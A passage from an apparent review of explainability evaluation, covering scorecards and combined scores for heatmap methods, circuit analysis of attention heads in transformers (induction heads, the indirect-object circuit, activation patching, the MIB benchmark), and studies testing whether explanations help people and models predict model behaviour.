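
Contrastivity measures how much a method's importance values differ between classes, such as positive and negative. Attention's low score reflects a real limitation, since one set of weights can't show why the model chose one answer over another. But a method could score well by highlighting different random words for each class.

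None of the four metrics measures how the model's output changes when the highlighted words are removed. The robustness test edits the text but measures only how the explanation changes. Mersha and colleagues nevertheless recommend attention for applications where "stability and reliability are paramount". Their results support the claim of stability but not of reliability, and on DeBERTa-xlarge the attention heatmaps hardly agreed with the experts.

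### Ratings without a test

Novack's scorecard has a criterion for faithfulness, but someone has to rate it by judgement. The other criteria are comprehensibility, consistency, accessibility (how easily users can get the explanation) and optimization clarity (how much it helps engineers improve the system). Each gets a rating from 1 to 5, and the overall score is the average. Novack rated four types of model, and also language models combined with a separate monitoring system:

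| Type of system | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Consistency | Accessibility | Optimization clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Neural networks | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Transformers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Large language models | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Language models with monitoring | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.8 |

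K-nearest neighbours classifies a new case by looking up the most similar known cases. Novack gives a one-line reason for each rating. For example, he gives language models 2 for faithfulness because their written reasoning doesn't reveal their actual reasoning, and 5 for comprehensibility because the written reasoning is easy to read. He names no specific models, test data or panel of raters, so the ratings are best read as one practitioner's opinion.

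The categories also overlap, so GPT-4 belongs in three rows with three different scores. The scores differ because Novack considers a different kind of explanation in each row: tools such as LIME for neural networks, attention maps for transformers, and written reasoning for language models. He is therefore rating combinations of model and explanation rather than models alone.

The monitoring system looks up past cases similar to a new output. Novack says this lets a team explain that the model responded as it did because it had seen something similar before. That doesn't follow, since two outputs can be alike for different reasons. The 5 for consistency also applies to the lookup rather than the language model, because the lookup always finds the same past cases for the same output. Novack had a commercial interest in the subject, since he wrote the article as a product manager at Aiceberg,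 helping companies build explainability into their AI systems.

### How averaging hides failures

Novack's ratings contradict the claim, in his restatement of the scorecard, that an unsound or inconsistent explanation will have a score that reflects this, however readable it is. Language models get 2 for faithfulness and 1 for consistency, while transformers get 3 for both, yet language models score higher overall because they get 5 for both readability and easy access. For transformers to score higher, faithfulness would have to count more than three times as much as each of the other criteria.

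Any weighted average allows this kind of compensation. Suppose a bank compares two systems that explain loan decisions:

| System | Faithfulness | Readability | Stability | Equal weights | Faithfulness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, faithfulness makes up 33.3% of the score, and the bank would choose A, whose explanations are easy to read but mostly wrong about the model. B wins once faithfulness makes up more than 37.5%, for example if it counts double. A system with perfect readability and stability but zero faithfulness would tie with B under equal weights.

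The scores of Mersha and colleagues contain a real example. They combine their four metrics with equal weights, after subtracting robustness from 1 so that higher is better:

$$\mathrm{CWS} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(\text{agreement} + \text{consistency} + \text{contrastivity} + (1 - \text{robustness})\big)$$

On the film reviews with DeBERTa-xlarge, this gives LIME 0.881 and attention 0.524. If only robustness and consistency count, attention scores 0.996 and LIME 0.990. Mersha and colleagues say that users can change the weights to suit their purpose, but none of the metrics measures faithfulness, so users who care most about it can't give it more weight.

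Equal weights don't give the metrics equal influence either. Apart from Grad-CAM, the methods have consistency scores between 0.9775 and 0.9999, so consistency changes the difference between any two of their combined scores by less than 0.006. Human agreement varies much more, and it accounts for 63% of LIME's lead over attention. The combined score therefore depends largely on plausibility.

Some of the published combined scores don't match the formula. For the same film reviews and model, the formula gives layer-wise relevance propagation 0.553, while Mersha and colleagues report 0.681. Of the six methods in that column, only SHAP has a score that matches the formula. Grad-CAM's consistency of −0.9749 is odd, because it would mean that its explanations differ most where attention differs least. Comparing a distance with a similarity by mistake would reverse the sign, but the paper doesn't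 give enough detail to confirm that this happened.

Reporting the components separately and setting a minimum for those that matter most would be safer. A bank could require a faithfulness of at least 0.6 before comparing readability, which would rule out system A. Novack's restatement already separates the criteria into two groups. He uses faithfulness and consistency to decide whether people can trust an explanation, and the other three criteria to decide whether it is useful. On his ratings, language models average 1.5 for trust and 4 for usefulness. A buyer would learn more from those two numbers than from the overall 3.0.

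### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can still run some tests of faithfulness on a closed model, although limited access restricts what they can learn. Anyone who can send prompts can compare a rationale with random sets of words, as ICE does. If the interface doesn't report probabilities, they can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

gSMILE already produces most of the data needed for such a test. Its users could fit the heatmap on some of the altered prompts and check whether it predicts the outputs for the rest. A good result would show that the heatmap describes how the model's output depends on the words of the prompt. It wouldn't show how the model turns those words into an answer.

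Such scores apply only to the model versions tested. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 are several generations behind the models companies sell in late 2026, so the published rankings are of little use to a buyer now. Ahmed and colleagues and Dehghani and colleagues have released their code, so others can run it on newer models. But if BELL's reference answers do come from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, a newer model that solved a problem in a better way could lose points because its answer was less similar to the reference answers.

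## How circuit analysis uses attention patterns

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also use attention weights, but as evidence about one step of a computation rather than as an explanation of the output. They look for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that they claim produces a particular behaviour. A head's attention pattern, all the weights it computes for a text, may suggest what the head does in the circuit. The researchers then change the head's output and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted.

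### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues combine a head's query and key matrices, which set its attention weights, into a single matrix, and do the same with the value and output matrices, which determine what it copies:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

They call the computation through the first matrix the QK circuit and the computation through the second the OV circuit. In a model with one attention layer and no feedforward blocks, both are easy to write out. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position *i*, and let $W_U$ be the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, the numbers that the final softmax converts into probabilities. Ignoring word order, the attention score and the effect of token *j* on the logits are

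$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W_{QK}\, e_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij}\; e_j\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

Which words become more likely depends on the token being copied, not on the token that attends to it. The attention weight only scales the effect. With the attention weights fixed, the logits of such a model are a linear function of its tokens.

This split explains an error that Elhage and colleagues often found in one-layer models. Suppose a head raises the probability of *mind* after "keep … in" and of *bay* after "keep … at". The head has to attend to *keep* from both *in* and *at*, and what it copies from *keep* has to raise the probability of both *mind* and *bay*. It therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. A heatmap would show the attention to *keep* but not the reason for the error.

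The full tables are too large to read, however. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV table alone has about 2.5 billion entries.

### Induction heads

With two attention layers, one head can use what another has copied. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, it makes B more likely after the next A. Take a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains "Aunt" again:

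1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at *Sally* attends to the token before it and copies its identity. The vector at *Sally* now contains the information that the previous token was *Aunt*.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second *Aunt* computes a query from the current token. Its QK circuit matches this query with keys that contain "the previous token was *Aunt*", so the highest score goes to *Sally*.
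3. The OV circuit copies the identity of *Sally* and raises its logit, so the model predicts *Sally* as the next word.

The mechanism needs at least two layers, because an earlier head has to supply the information about the previous token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the first head's output changes the second head's keys. The mechanism doesn't depend on which words A and B are, and they confirmed that induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens. They later corrected a software error in their analysis of one small model and found that two of its induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

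The induction head's attention pattern is informative because it shows which word the model is about to copy. The previous-token head's pattern shows only that each token attends to the one before it, not that the prediction depends on this head.

Elhage and colleagues say that gradient methods may also miss the first *Aunt*. Its influence reaches the induction head through the key, and when a position already has nearly all the attention weight, changing its score barely changes that weight. The slope of the softmax weight $a$ with respect to the score is $a(1-a)$, which is about 0.01 when $a$ is 0.99.

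### From small models to large ones

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. The loss is higher when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. If the average loss is 2.6 at the 500th token and 3.0 at the 50th, the score is −0.4.

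"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers during training and removed individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same period. When the architecture was changed so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement also occurred at that time. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

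They rated the strength of their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feedforward blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

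For large models, the main evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is that the heads form at the same point in training as in-context learning improves. Some other change at that point could be responsible for the improvement.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from somewhat larger models. The researchers set the output of every induction head to zero while the models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result. But predicting artificial sequences may depend on induction more than predicting ordinary text does.

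### Activation patching

Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including information unrelated to the question. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one relevant respect and replace a component's output on the first text with its output on the second.

A model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. The logit difference is the logit of *Mary* minus the logit of *John*. Suppose it is 3.5, but falls to 1.5 when researchers replace one head's output with its output on the same sentence with other names. The head's original output then contained information about the names that accounts for 2 points of the difference. If the difference stays at 3.5, either the head contributed nothing specific to these names or another head made up for the change.

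Replacing a component's values with its values from another text partly avoids Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that attention weights set by hand might never arise in the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that the component actually produces the replacement values for some input. The combination can still be unusual, because part of the model has values from one text and the rest has values from another.

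### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two.

They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component receives from another and leaves the component's other direct connections alone. They identified 26 heads that together carry out three steps: find the name that occurs twice, reduce attention to it, and copy the remaining name. For several groups of heads, the attention pattern alone would be misleading:

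| Heads | What they attend to | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | *Mary* | Raise the logit of *Mary* |
| Negative name movers | *Mary* | Lower the logit of *Mary* |
| S-inhibition heads | The second *John* | Make the name movers attend less to *John* |
| Induction heads | The word after the first *John* | Mark the position of the first *John* |
| Backup name movers | Different names, depending on the head | Copy *Mary* when the name movers are missing |

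Name movers and negative name movers would produce similar heatmaps, although name movers push the model toward the answer and negative name movers push it away. To tell them apart, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's OV circuit and checked which logits rose. The name passed in was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time for name movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. When they repeated the test on negative name movers with the sign reversed, the figure was 98%.

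The S-inhibition heads give the second *John* an average weight of 0.51, but they normally work against *John* as the answer. Wang and colleagues showed this by patching what these heads pass to the name movers, which then attended more to the first *John* and less to *Mary*. A reader who saw only the heatmap might conclude that the S-inhibition heads support *John*.

The induction heads also differ from the textbook account. They attend to the word after the first *John*, as expected, but the circuit uses their output to mark a position rather than to predict that word. Altering the position information from these heads and the duplicate-token heads, which detect the repeated name, had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of that effect.

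When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, took over. A small change after removing a component therefore doesn't prove that the model wasn't using it.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit against three criteria. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the full model and *C* the circuit. They ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This replacement, called mean ablation, removes the information about which name is the answer but keeps grammatical information that all the sentences share.

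A circuit $C$ is faithful if its performance $F(C)$ is close to the full model's performance $F(M)$. The gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46 for the 26 heads, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. This test resembles the sufficiency test for heatmaps, but it keeps components of the model instead of words.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same heads are missing from both. For every set of heads *K* in the circuit,

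$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and either one is enough for the answer. A researcher who finds only the first gets perfect faithfulness. But if we remove the first circuit from both sides, the researcher's account predicts failure while the model still answers correctly through the second.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head *v* there should be some set *K* of other heads in the circuit for which

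$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set *K* is needed because a redundant head may matter only once its substitutes are gone.

The circuit did reasonably well on minimality, since each part contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference. The results on completeness were mixed. The gap was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference.

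They also tested a simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it looked better than the full circuit on that measure alone. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating *Mary* should cause errors. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred *John* 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned *John* instead, the model preferred *John* only 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one could have found these examples without the circuit.

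The account covers only part of the computation. The main experiments did not intervene on the feedforward blocks, but the model could no longer do the task when every feedforward block after the first layer was removed.

### Why a head attends where it does

An attention pattern shows that a head attended to *Sally*, but not what in the two vectors made the score high. The attribution graphs that Anthropic researchers had used to trace computations inside Claude didn't show this either, because they held attention patterns fixed. For the text about Aunt Sally, such a graph showed only that the model predicted *Sally* because it attended to that name.

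Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a vector into a few active features, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If feature *f* has strength $c_{if}$ at position *i* and direction $u_f$, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{f,\,g} c_{if}\, c_{jg}\, \big(u_f\, W_{QK}\, u_g^{\top}\big) + \text{remaining terms}$$

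Some terms pair a feature at the attending position with a feature at the position it attends to. The others involve a constant part of the vectors or the autoencoder's reconstruction error. To connect the scores to the output, Kamath and colleagues also computed how much each head contributes to the link between two features. That contribution is an attention weight multiplied by what the OV circuit passes on.

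In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heads that copied *Sally* combined a general tendency to attend to names with a match between features for names of aunts and uncles, which is broader than an exact match on *Aunt*. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at *Sally* from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating *Sally* and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so other heads had apparently been compensating, as in the indirect-object circuit.

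Another case shows that an averaged heatmap could hide which heads are attending to a word. The model had to say whether the colour of a banana is yellow or, in another version, red. Heads at the colour word attended to *banana* in both versions, but the heads were different. One set responded to a match between colour and object and led to "yes", while the other responded to a mismatch and led to "no". Weakening a *yellow* feature and adding a *red* one in the queries of these heads shifted attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer to "no".

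The method explains attention scores rather than attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for all positions, but they still have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. In a multiple-choice example, they found that the model attended to the right option through a "correct answer" feature. The autoencoder's errors prevented them from fully tracing where that feature came from.

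Their explanations also depend on whether the features and their descriptions are accurate. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds features in the query-key space differently and reports how much of an attention score those features leave unexplained. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals from earlier components that cause a head to attend to a particular token.

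### The same circuit with different scores

A circuit's score depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model, just as a heatmap's score depends on how they remove words. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the indirect-object circuit, which had scored 87% with the original method. Other reasonable methods produced scores from below 0%, where the circuit rates the wrong name as more likely than the right one, to above 100%, where its margin in favor of the right name is larger than the full model's.

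They found that removing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Replacing outputs with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference wasn't statistically significant when they removed connections. The score also depended on whether they averaged before or after dividing. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 2 and 0.2, the ratio of the averages is 54%, while the average of the two ratios is 125%.

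Miller and colleagues argue that different ablation methods partly test different tasks. Setting outputs to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit has to include the components that supply it. Mean ablation keeps that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. No single circuit is therefore best for a set of sentences, and a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a description of the ablation.

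The 87% was also an average. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, so the circuit did not match the model on many of them.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes these choices so that researchers can compare methods. Its four main tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, answering simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and answering school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and every text comes with a fixed counterpart for activation patching.

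Faithfulness here is the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit recovers, where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used this number for two different purposes, to find components that help with a task and to reproduce everything a model does, including its mistakes. They therefore use two metrics. Both cover circuits $C_k$ of many sizes, where *k* is the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps:

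$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

A high circuit performance ratio (CPR) means that the circuits do the task well, and a circuit-model distance (CMD) of 0 means that they match the model exactly. These goals can conflict. On the indirect object task in Gemma-2, the leading method in the original comparison had a CPR of 3.20, so on average its circuits preferred the right name more than three times as strongly as the model did. It also had a CMD of 0.04 on the same task. For any one set of circuits, CPR can exceed CMD by at most 1, so the method must have selected different circuits for each metric.

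Some of the CMD results, for which lower is better, were:

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | Harder science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching, components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
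| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Same, with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would show, because patching every connection separately takes too long in large models. The version with integrated gradients did best on average over both metrics. The information flow routes method uses no interventions and keeps a connection if one component's output resembles the next component's input. It did worse than random selection on two of these tasks.

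A low CMD is weak evidence that a method works well for the small circuits that people might be able to understand, because circuits with up to 5% of the connections make up only a twentieth of the range of sizes. Under the benchmark's calculation, a method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the connections and everything with 5% or more would still get a CMD of about 0.03.

MIB also includes a small model trained to use a known circuit. Attribution patching with integrated gradients ranked a connection from that circuit above one outside it 71% of the time, and another variant did so 81% of the time. Patching each connection separately did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than chance, although it had the best CMD on GPT-2, at 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time can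 miss their joint effects.

Another part of MIB tests whether researchers can locate a concept inside a model, such as whether to carry the one in addition. If certain features represent this concept, then replacing their values during 17 + 25 with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama, the best method produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in its best layer. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. When the concept was the answer to an easier science question, autoencoder features averaged 74% in Llama and neurons averaged 85%. The test used publicly available autoencoders rather than the ones Kamath and colleagues used, but the result is a reason to test such features before relying on them to explain attention.

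### Circuit scores since the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the importance scores from four existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for indirect objects in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for attribution patching with integrated gradients. Another team repeatedly resampled the training texts and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. Their method had some of the lowest CMD scores, such as 0.01 for indirect objects in Qwen-2.5. On multiple choice in Llama, however, it scored 0.45, much worse than simple attribution patching at 0.09.

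A circuit can also depend on the wording of the texts used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences that mention the correct name first had a faithfulness score of −0.12 on such sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the names in the other order. The highest score for any pairing of indirect-object sentence types was 0.42.

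Many researchers still select circuits by faithfulness alone. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models distinguish living from non-living things, keeps the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. It calculates a ratio for each text pair and then averages the ratios. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores on the indirect-object circuit when they calculated faithfulness in this order. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, instead evaluates circuits in six ways. It measures faithfulness under different interventions, and also tests whether the same circuit appears when the data are resampled and whether the circuit maintains its performance on several kinds of altered input.

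*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same discovery method and found that the more faithful circuit sometimes did worse on new test texts. In one group of pairs where this happened, with the removed parts set to zero, the more faithful circuit did an average of 11.75 percentage points worse. That average leaves out pairs that faithfulness put in the right order, so it isn't the expected loss in performance from using faithfulness to choose a circuit.

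## Do explainability scores measure understanding?

Faithfulness scores for heatmaps and circuits compare an explanation with a model. They don't measure what anyone learns from the explanation. A high score is a sign of understanding only if people given high-scoring explanations come to understand the model better. Researchers need a separate measure of understanding to test that.

### Three senses of understanding

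In interpretability research, understanding a model can mean any of three abilities:

- predicting what the model will do on new inputs, which researchers call simulatability;
- knowing the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the model gets from input to output;
- changing the model's behaviour as intended.

One hostile review site puts a double dash before each reviewer's name, and the classifier relies on that dash as a sign of a negative review. A reader who notices that the site's reviews are nearly always classified as negative can predict the output for new reviews from the site without noticing the dash. An engineer who routinely strips punctuation from the training data may remove the classifier's bias against the site without learning what caused it. A researcher who traces the bias to the dash knows an important part of the mechanism, but may predict poorly on texts without a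 dash, where the classifier relies on thousands of other cues.

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) point out in *ALMANACS* that an "explanation" that simply copied the model's weights would allow perfect prediction with very little understanding. They still chose prediction as their test, because a fully faithful and complete explanation should make the model's behaviour predictable. If an explanation doesn't help with prediction, it is unfaithful, incomplete or in a form that the reader can't use.

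### Testing whether people predict better

In a simulatability study, people predict a model's outputs with and without explanations, and the difference in accuracy measures how much the explanations helped. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) set out to avoid several problems with this design. If participants see the explanation for the case they must predict, it may reveal the model's output. LIME's display, for example, includes a predicted output. If the model is usually right, participants can predict its outputs by working out the correct answers themselves, without considering the model.

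Hase and Bansal explained one set of examples and tested people on another, and balanced the test cases between correct and incorrect model outputs. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input with its output and predicted what the model would do with an edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

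The study compared five explanation methods on film review sentences and on records from which a model predicted people's income, using over 2,100 responses from 32 trained undergraduates. On the film reviews, accuracy without explanations was 62.7%, and the methods changed it by between −1.9 and +3.8 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence intervals extended at least 9 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement.

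Two of the 20 comparisons Hase and Bansal reported were significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points, and a method that compares an input with similar known cases raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. Chance alone would make about one of the 20 significant at the 5% level.

They also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the model produced its output. The ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped on the counterfactual test. A score based on user ratings would therefore have been a poor guide to understanding, even if understanding means only the ability to predict the model's behavior.

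*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the participants in the forward test with a trained model. After 16 training examples, its accuracy was 94.2% with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% without explanations. People had reached 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7%, which gives the same ranking. But the trained model received the explanation of the case it had to predict. LIME's weights approximately add up to the output, so the trained model may have learned to get the answer from the weights.

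### Attention heatmaps in a prediction test

Mills and colleagues tested attention, which Hase and Bansal did not. They wrote yes-or-no questions about unusual scenarios in 12 areas, including hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so general knowledge helps only a little in predicting what a model will say. The test questions also contain details that don't appear in the examples.

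GPT-4 had to predict the probability of "yes" for two open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each question, it saw ten similar questions with the model's answers, either alone or with explanations. The attention explanation listed the 25 tokens with the highest attention weights in the last layer. The scores below measure the distance between predicted and actual probabilities, so lower is better:

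| Basis for the prediction | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier answers, without GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Ten examples, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| With attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| With Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| With the model's own written reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With similar questions answered differently | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Attention made no difference on average, and no other method helped reliably. But GPT-4 can use a good explanation, at least for a simple model. Mills and colleagues built an artificial model whose workings they knew. Giving GPT-4 a vague but true description of the model lowered the distance from 0.54 to 0.30, and giving it the exact weights lowered the distance to 0.16.

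Ten people also did part of the test. Each worked for 40 hours, and together they answered 1,848 prompts. Across the five areas covered, no type of explanation was clearly better than no explanation. Attention did help people in one area, hiring decisions, where it hadn't helped GPT-4.

This is direct evidence against a common use of attention heatmaps, but it covers only one version of them. A list of 25 tokens leaves out the attention weights, and the last layer may be a poor choice because each vector there contains information from many positions. The models are also small and old by current standards.

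### Recent studies with language models

More recent studies have mostly tested explanations that models write themselves. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict how it would answer an altered version of each question. Participants then predicted again after seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

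Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct answers out of 700. A difference this small could be due to chance. Participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The study had no group that saw the question twice without an explanation, so some of that rise may come from seeing it a second time. If the explanations caused most of the rise, they made people surer of their predictions without making the predictions much more accurate. Hong and Roth describe cases in which a plausible detail in an explanation led a participant to abandon a correct prediction.

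Language models in the same role gained far more from the explanations. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 31 points on average, and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time. A score that uses a language model as the reader may therefore be a poor measure of how much explanations help human readers.

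The second study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, included highlighted text but used only models as readers. It took 1,204 pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini predicted a model's answer to one question after seeing its answer to the other, with or without an explanation. The highlights came from a method that alters parts of the text and measures the effect, and attention was not among the methods. The table shows the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions:

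| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Highlighted evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Here, single words did not help readers predict the model's behavior, even though the method had found those words by measuring their effect. Showing up to three words helped only slightly. Attention heatmaps also mark individual tokens, so a heatmap could score well on faithfulness and still not help a reader predict what the model will do.

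The large gains from written reasoning don't necessarily come from information specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the gain seems to come from information about the passage and the question that helps predict any competent model's answers. Mills and colleagues used questions without correct answers to avoid this problem.

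Simulatability tests can detect explanations that are badly wrong. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen. Predictions based on those explanations were 45.2 percentage points less precise than predictions based on its normal explanations. The difference between two reasonable attribution methods would probably be much smaller.

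### Attention as a teaching aid for other models

The best evidence in favour of attention comes from Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*. They trained one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. During training, some students also received explanations of the teacher's outputs. At test time, no student did, so explanations couldn't give away the answers. If *f* is the teacher and *g* the student, the score is the share of new texts on which they agree:

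$$A = \Pr\big[\,g(x) = f(x)\,\big]$$

The teacher was a BERT model that classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Each explanation marked the top 10% of tokens in a review. Students used the marks in one of two ways. Some learned to put their own attention on the marked tokens, and others learned to predict which tokens carried marks as a second task. The results for the second approach, with 8,000 training reviews, were:

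| Explanation | BERT-base student | BERT-large student | Recurrent student without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Random tokens | 94.5 | 94.4 | 86.4 |
| LIME | 95.0 | 95.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 95.2 | 95.1 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 96.6 | 96.1 | 88.3 |

Attention ranked first for both BERT students under both training approaches, and first or close to first for the recurrent students. Pruthi and colleagues also tried a trick that defeats some other tests, marking the start of the review when the answer was positive and the next stretch when it was negative. The trick generally didn't help the students, because they weren't given the marks at test time.

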